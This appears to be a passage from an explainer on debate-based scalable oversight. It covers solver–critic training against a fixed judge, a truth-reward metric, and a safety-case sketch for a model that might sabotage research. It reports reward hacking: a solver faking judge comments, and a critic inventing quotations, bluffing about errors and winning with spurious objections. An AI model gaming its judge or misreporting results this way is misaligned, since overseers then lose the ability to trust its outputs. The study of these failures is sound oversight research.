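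This is evidence that training on a judge's verdicts can make arguments more useful to that judge. It is weak evidence about overseeing models stronger than the judge, because this judge was a much more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was not having the story.

### Training a solver and a critic together

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which nothing was hidden from the judge. RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human evaluators. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition mathematics as both solver and critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The solver's reward was $r$, the fraction of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was $1 - r$. In the baseline, there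 was no critic.

The lone solver soon learned to exploit the judge, a behavior called reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into about 90% of its solutions, and by 60%, into nearly all of them. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

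With the critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, and the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for right answers. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The difference of 2 points is small, but the accuracy also held up as training went on. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider this more important, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

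The critic's behaviour is less encouraging. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it. They report that in a concurrent project by Wells and others, the solver's accuracy also improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

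When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic invented quotations and bluffed about errors. A rebuttal from the solver helped in this case but made no difference with the normal judge. The trained solver was more accurate than it would have been without a critic, but the trained critic is unsuitable for a reader who wants to know what is wrong with an explanation.

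The judge was also told to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning, so a critic who exposes a false step in a solution with the right answer is supposed to lose. The potassium explanation would earn full reward from a perfect judge despite its false step 3, as it would in the prover-verifier game. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figures don't show whether the reasoning was sound, and say the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to subjects without checkable answers. Elasky and colleagues also wanted verdicts to use as rewards, but they didn't train on them.

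### Measuring what a protocol rewards

Judge accuracy can be a poor guide to what training will do. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much more a model earns for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Let $p_\top$ be the judge's probability for the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_\bot$ the judge's probability for the false answer after a model has argued for that. The agent score difference is

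$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

Suppose the judge ends at 0.8 after hearing a truthful model and at 0.6 after hearing a lying one:

- The truthful model earns $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$.
- The lying model earns $\log 0.6 \approx -0.51$.

The difference is about 0.29, so telling the truth has a slight advantage. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1 because they come from different conversations.

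The measure can disagree sharply with judge accuracy. Take a judge who believes whatever the model says, and a model that currently tells the truth 95% of the time. Compare this with a sceptical judge who puts 70% on the right answer whichever side the model argues for:

| Judge | $p_\top$ | $p_\bot$ | ASD | Average probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
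| Sceptical | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 70% |

A user who needs answers today should copy the first judge, but a developer who wants a training reward should choose the second. The first rewards lies as much as the truth, so the model could become less honest than it is now without losing any reward. The choice between open and assigned consultancy raises the same issue, but the score difference doesn't require guessing how often the model will lie. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same debate whichever side is scored, so $p_\bot = 1 - p_\top$ and the two measures agree.

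In a trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues with grade-school mathematics problems, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 on a bounded version of the measure, which has a maximum of 2. A judge that ignored the models scored 1.24, and one that read a single argument, as in RLHF, scored 1.23. Consultancy in which the judge could ask questions scored below 0.4, apparently because the conversation let the consultant persuade the judge. The trial used only 100 problems and one judge model, and the models lied because they were instructed to. A model that had learned to deceive through training might be better at it.

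The score compares true answers with false ones, but the same calculation would also compare two explanations of one answer. If a lay judge gives both versions of the potassium explanation 80%, the difference is zero, so training on that judge's verdicts would not help remove the false step.

### From winning debates to a safety case

Even if training on debates rewards the truth, a developer would have to show more before relying on the resulting model. Buhl and colleagues set out what else is needed in a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their setting, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman model for its own research, and the danger is that the model sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. By "honest" they mean that the model's outputs are correct.

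| Claim | Evidence it would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned to play the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that good players can exist, and signs that training has settled | The model may avoid strategies that it doesn't want training to reinforce |
| A model that plays this well is rarely wrong | A proof about the protocol, and tests of the human judges | Judges' consistent mistakes |
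| It stays that way in use | Continued training on debates about its actual work | Training must keep up with new situations |
| Rare errors can't do serious harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Misleading statements that are not technically false |

The experiments mainly address the first two claims. Kenton and colleagues had solvers and critics from different stages of training play each other, and found that neither side clearly improved after about 40% of the training steps. This is consistent with training having settled, but it can't rule out a better strategy that neither side ever tried. They also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and the training rewards overcame the instruction. This is mildly reassuring, but they call it a mild test, and a model with a learned motive to deceive may be harder to correct than one instructed to give wrong answers.

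To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate in which human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. The developer would have to show that the actual debates reach nearly the same conclusions, and that those conclusions are mostly true. The protocols designed to prevent obfuscated arguments address the first requirement. Occasional careless verdicts do little to undermine the second because they average out over training, but consistent mistakes don't, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how quickly a model can find them. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. Carro and colleagues cite recent theoretical work suggesting that a diverse panel of judges would reduce the risk.

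A false argument could also use one word in two senses. An explanation might show that a patient's potassium is "normal", meaning the level in the blood, and later rely on "normal" potassium in the whole body. Each sub-claim is true in its own sense, so a judge who sees only one of them can't notice the switch. Buhl and colleagues say cross-examination can catch this, but the protocol they based their sketch on doesn't include cross-examination.

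None of these training experiments tests the last two claims. The fourth claim depends on numbers that a developer would have to estimate for each use. If the model takes 1,000 actions between resets and 1% of them are wrong, it makes about ten errors. The developer must then argue that ten errors couldn't ruin the research even if a hostile model had chosen each one.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after it has been built. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch does plan for continued training during use, and its main purpose is to identify missing research.

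### Testing whether the winning arguments are true

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers. Radhakrishnan had proposed a stricter version of this test: train the judge on several tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train the debaters on a new task to see whether the judge still reaches the right answers. Both tests would miss a false step behind a right answer. Expert-marked explanations could fill that gap:

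1. Researchers choose a subject that played no part in training the judge, and freeze the judge.
2. They train the debaters on the judge's verdicts alone.
3. They collect explanations written before and after training and mix them together.
4. Experts mark the errors without knowing when the model wrote each explanation or whether the judge accepted it.

The experts have to mark rejected explanations as well as accepted ones. Researchers can then calculate $c$ from the marks, and $a$ and $b$ by comparing the marks with the judge's verdicts, to see which of these values training has changed. The experts should also mark whether the critic's winning objections were real, since the critic may learn to win with false objections even as the solver improves.

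Before training, a developer can use existing datasets such as *FindTheFlaws* to measure how often a judge accepts flawed explanations, but experts still have to mark the explanations that the trained model writes. Those marks must stay out of training, so a developer who rewards a model for matching expert reasons, as Kong and colleagues did with their proof checker, needs a separate set of expert marks for the test.

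Clinicians needed half an hour per medical question. At that rate, marking 200 explanations from before training and 200 from after would take 200 hours. The difference in the share of correct explanations would have a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a change as large as the 24-point rise in accepted errors that Wen and colleagues found. To measure an improvement as small as the 4 points in the debate experiment, experts would have to mark about 2,400 explanations over 1,200 hours.
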